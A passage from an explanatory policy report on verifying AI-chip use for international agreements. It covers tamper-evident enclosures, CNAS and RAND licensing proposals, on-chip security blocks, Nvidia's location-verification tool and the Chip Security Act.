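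Even rare false alarms would be costly. If each enclosure had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, a company with 100,000 enclosures would lose about 100 of them a year, or 800 chips if each enclosure held eight. An alarm during a training run could also interrupt work on thousands of other chips.

False alarms are also a problem for the Verifier, because they can hide real attacks. If 100 false alarms are expected each year, chance could easily produce 90 or 110, so ten attempted break-ins would not stand out in the total. Someone would have to examine each unit that raised an alarm.

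A false alarm does less damage if the enclosure only erases its key, because an inspector could check the unit and install a new key, whereas a chip with blown fuses is permanently unusable. An agreement that relies on inspections could therefore reasonably settle for key erasure. Permanent disabling makes more sense where the Verifier fears losing access altogether.

### Prototypes and tests

TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists its work among the proposed ways to verify AI use. In a job notice that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, the company claims that its product prevents modifications to AI chips even at the scale of nanometres, but no published test appears to support this. Another team, in an undated entry in the PL Network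 directory, reports showing prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and other venues.

The clearest public test covers only the response to tampering. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a BSides Las Vegas talk, reported eight attempts to physically destroy the chip in Nvidia's P100, an older data-centre GPU. Four attempts shattered or otherwise destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker left for future work both connecting the destruction mechanism to a tamper detector and making it safe to transport.

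Scher and Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) that one version of flexHEG could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, after which companies could retrofit it to existing chips. Two years later, the published work still seems to consist of designs and separate components. No team with a state's money, laboratories and time appears to have publicly attacked any of the prototypes.

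## What CNAS, RAND and others propose to close the gap

Nobody has shown that an AI chip can withstand attack by a state, so the main proposals begin with weaker protection and improve it in steps. CNAS proposed such a plan in January 2024. Chip makers would first use firmware updates to add an operating licence to exported chips. Each chip would periodically need a new key from its manufacturer or a regulator, and would stop working without one. The next chips would be tamper-evident, for use in places that inspectors can visit. Later generations would move towards tamper-proofing to reduce reliance on inspections.

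### Licences first

The early licences in CNAS's plan would have the weakest protection, yet CNAS wants them on chips bound for countries where smuggling is likely, and a smuggled chip may end up with an open adversary. But the licences would be added to existing export controls. If someone broke the licences, the United States would be no worse off than before, unless it had meanwhile approved sales it would otherwise have refused.

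Unlike an inspection, a licence can also work on a chip that nobody can find, because the chip stops by itself when the licence runs out. Petrie points out that an "off" signal might never arrive, because the owner can shield the chip and keep it off the internet.

In the longer term, CNAS wants a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would let the chip run only with valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, if applicable, a current licence. An owner could not stay on an old version to exploit a known flaw. This would help against software flaws, but much less against hardware flaws that no update can fix. It would also give a lot of power to whoever approves the updates, since new firmware could change what the chip reports.

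CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could develop all this in 18 months to four years, and expected physical security to be the hardest part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the CNAS researchers allowed another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If companies started in December 2026, the whole process would take five and a half to eight years and end between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

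To get companies started, CNAS recommended an executive order creating a working group of several agencies, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also proposed "advance export market commitments", in which the Commerce Department would specify a set of security features and make promises about foreign sales to companies that built them. For example, the department might promise to approve more sales to lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend export controls to more countries. This would require no public money, because the companies' reward would be revenue they would otherwise lose to export controls.

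CNAS's other near-term idea was a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of current AI chips. This is probably the cheapest item in the plan and one of the most useful, because the chips seem to get little outside testing. A successful claim would show that a chip was not ready, but an unclaimed prize would be weak evidence that the chip could withstand states, which can spend more and keep their methods secret.

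### RAND's research list

RAND also studied licences, which a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues calls offline licensing. Each licence permits a set amount of computation, and the chip does not need a constant internet connection to receive the next one. According to Ansari, RAND observed that Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, instructions and memory accesses. Designers could add logic that stops the chip when a counter reaches the licence's limit. Ansari thinks this would be the cheapest way to meter an AI chip but also the weakest, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and they are accessible through firmware.

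If the counters were secure, licences could enforce a training limit. In the earlier example, a company had 10,000 chips and the agreement forbade training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The Verifier could license each chip for 10²² operations, enough for 116 days at full speed, and all the chips together could not exceed the limit, however the company connected them. But the company also needs licences to run finished models for customers. Once the Verifier issues these extra licences, it cannot tell from the licences alone whether the company used them for training.

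By July 2025, RAND's researchers were asking how two rival states could both trust the hardware. Baker and colleagues published a list of open research problems that month, including how to check that a manufactured chip matches its disclosed design. Someone would scan the finished chip's layout and compare it with the design files. A match would show that the factory had added nothing, but a flaw in the design itself would pass the check. Baker and colleagues therefore also want open-source, heavily vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing on the chip, which leading chip companies would then have to adopt.

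Other items would be needed even if the chip were perfectly secure. The Verifier needs a way to work out which program a chip ran and where its model and data were, when the Prover may have disguised all of them. Baker and colleagues also call for tamper-proof server enclosures and for pilot programmes, perhaps through voluntary commitments by companies. For red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a design to find its flaws, they suggest using companies, intelligence agencies or a NIST contest. They name government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA as possible funders.

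Baker and colleagues expect that a Prover could probably get around any technical verification until there is substantial progress on these problems. They think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could provide some assurance much sooner, because these need little new technology. How much is unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

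### In the chip or around it

CNAS proposes putting the trusted parts in the AI chip. Baker and colleagues agree that on-chip verification reveals the most about how a chip is used, and that it could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But this approach requires the Verifier to trust a very complicated product and the companies that made it. If the chips already in data centres turned out to be insecure, their owners might have to replace them, and replacing four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

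Off-chip verification uses separate devices that both sides have vetted. Engineers can design these devices for security, without the pressure for speed that shapes an AI chip, and can fit some of them to existing hardware. Baker and colleagues describe two types:

- A network tap intercepts the data that AI chips exchange, so that the Verifier can check whether the traffic fits the declared work. Baker and colleagues put flexHEG in this group, because its guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip.
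- Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, from which the Verifier estimates how much computing the data centre did in total. The Verifier also reruns parts of the declared work on a separate, trusted cluster. If the declarations are accurate and add up to the total, there is little room for hidden work.

Taps and sensors both have serious weaknesses. Establishing from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the declared program is still an open problem. The strongest taps would also need redesigned hardware next to the chip, which gives up part of the advantage of retrofitting. With sensors, the Verifier has to know how much power the declared workload should use. If that estimate could be wrong by 5%, a company with 10,000 chips could hide the work of 500 of them. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those 500 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days.

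The devices would also sit on the Prover's premises, where a state could attack them or run an extra cable around a tap. Off-chip verification therefore still needs good enclosures and inspections. But the parts that need protection can be simpler than an AI chip, and a failed device is cheaper to replace.

The off-chip approach looks like the only affordable one for chips already installed. On-chip features make more sense for future generations, because they add little to the cost of chips that companies will design anyway. Baker and colleagues would like both, developed independently, so a Prover that defeated one would still have to defeat the other.

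### Many locks, or seals and inspectors

Researchers who favour on-chip protection disagree about how to build it. Petrie's design from September 2025 spreads thousands of small security blocks through the chip, each of which works as follows:

1. The block generates a nonce, which the owner passes to whoever issues the licences.
2. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
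4. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip that it controls.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The main version of the block stores only a public key, which can check licences but not create them, so an owner would gain nothing by extracting it. This is an improvement on attestation, which depends on a secret key inside the chip. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

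Having thousands of blocks helps only if an attacker has to defeat them separately. A mistake in the licence check would appear in every block of the same design, so an attacker who found it could exploit them all. Petrie suggests combining several designs, some with different cryptography and some with none. But Petrie mainly considers attacks by a secret non-state project with about $1 billion, and treats defending against a state with physical access as a more ambitious goal.

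Ansari sees a different weakness, which is that the blocks are spread across the whole surface of the chip with no single protective boundary around them. An enclosed guarantee processor like flexHEG's is easier to protect, but an attacker has to defeat only that one processor. Ansari leans towards the enclosed processor for high-assurance uses, and suggests adapting the existing counters in the meantime for domestic regulation where cloud companies cooperate.

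Ansari also argues that treaty hardware does not need to be completely tamper-proof. The paper's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that states are not diverting nuclear material. Of the 20 mechanisms Ansari reviews, the ones a treaty needs most, such as on-chip computation meters, are the least developed. Tamper evidence requires less of the hardware, so it might be ready sooner.

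This standard is reasonable as long as the inspectors can stay. If an agreement also had to limit what a state did after expelling them, it would need something like Petrie's blocks, which would stop the chips once their allowances ran out. That technology is less proven, and it would work only if the state could not defeat it.

### What Nvidia and Congress have done

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a milder measure than CNAS's licences. It will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's export control office. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are where they should be.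 Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delays to assess location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A chip cannot reply faster than the signal can travel, so the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a one-millisecond round trip is at most 100 km away. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to identify a particular building.

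The software is best suited to users with little reason to tamper with it, such as a cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. It could also help against some covert smugglers. If the smuggler who filled a Malaysian data centre with 2,400 chips had been required to run it, the chips would have stopped reporting or reported a new location, and someone could have investigated. A more capable smuggler might extract the chips' keys and use them on a machine in Malaysia to fake the chips' responses. An open adversary could refuse to run the software, and nothing in Nvidia's announcement suggests that the chips would then stop working.

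Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, several times the number that Fleet Intelligence was known to cover in November 2026. For a treaty on AI training, knowing a chip's location is not enough, because a chip in a declared data centre can still train a forbidden model.

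Congress may go further than Nvidia with the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Eight members of both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that by 18 November, negotiators were considering the act for the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

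The committee's version might not lead to more secure chips, because it allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and Commerce could choose periodic on-site audits alone. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly objects that "periodic" need not mean random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, gave MIT Technology Review a different account on 12 November. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could of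 course track the chips, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Trade associations have also said that developers should validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test something at global scale without deploying it, and adds that working prototypes already run on H100 chips. Fleet Intelligence is on more than 100,000 GPUs, so it is hard to argue that location reporting by cooperative customers is infeasible, but such tools are still untested against an owner determined to fool them.

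Operating licences have made less progress. Foster originally planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. CNAS had hoped to start with licences because they needed only a firmware update, but licences also let one party turn off another's chips.

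### Who controls the switch

In July 2025 China accused Nvidia of putting back doors into its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025) and argued that such features would give hackers a way in. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* warns that foreign governments that distrust tracked chips may stop buying American technology, in which case the tracking would achieve little.

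Under CNAS's proposal, a chip's owner would make specific claims about its use, and the hardware would let others check those claims without seeing the owner's data. CNAS says verification needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors. Open designs would also help, because a buyer could examine the mechanism before installing it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Chip Security Act also prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

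These replies address the fear of a hidden switch fairly well, but a known switch can still be misused. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action. Petrie similarly proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the licensing key, so that nobody could steal it from one place and unlock every chip.

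Expiring licences and multi-party approval can work against each other. If chips run until someone orders them to stop, requiring more parties to approve that order protects the chips' owners. But if chips stop when their licence expires, each additional party that must sign a new licence gains a veto, because it can stop the chips by not signing.

If the United States and China each hold one key and a licence needs both signatures, either country can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If a licence needs only one signature, each country can license itself and the limit has no effect. Adding a third key holder and requiring any two signatures would solve this, but only if both countries trusted the third party to settle their disputes.

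A rival could not use a mechanism that only reports and shows tampering to turn off a country's AI chips, though the mechanism could still leak secrets or produce a false accusation. States that distrust each other would probably accept tamper-evident hardware and inspections more readily than licences, even though licences would still bind a state that had expelled inspectors.
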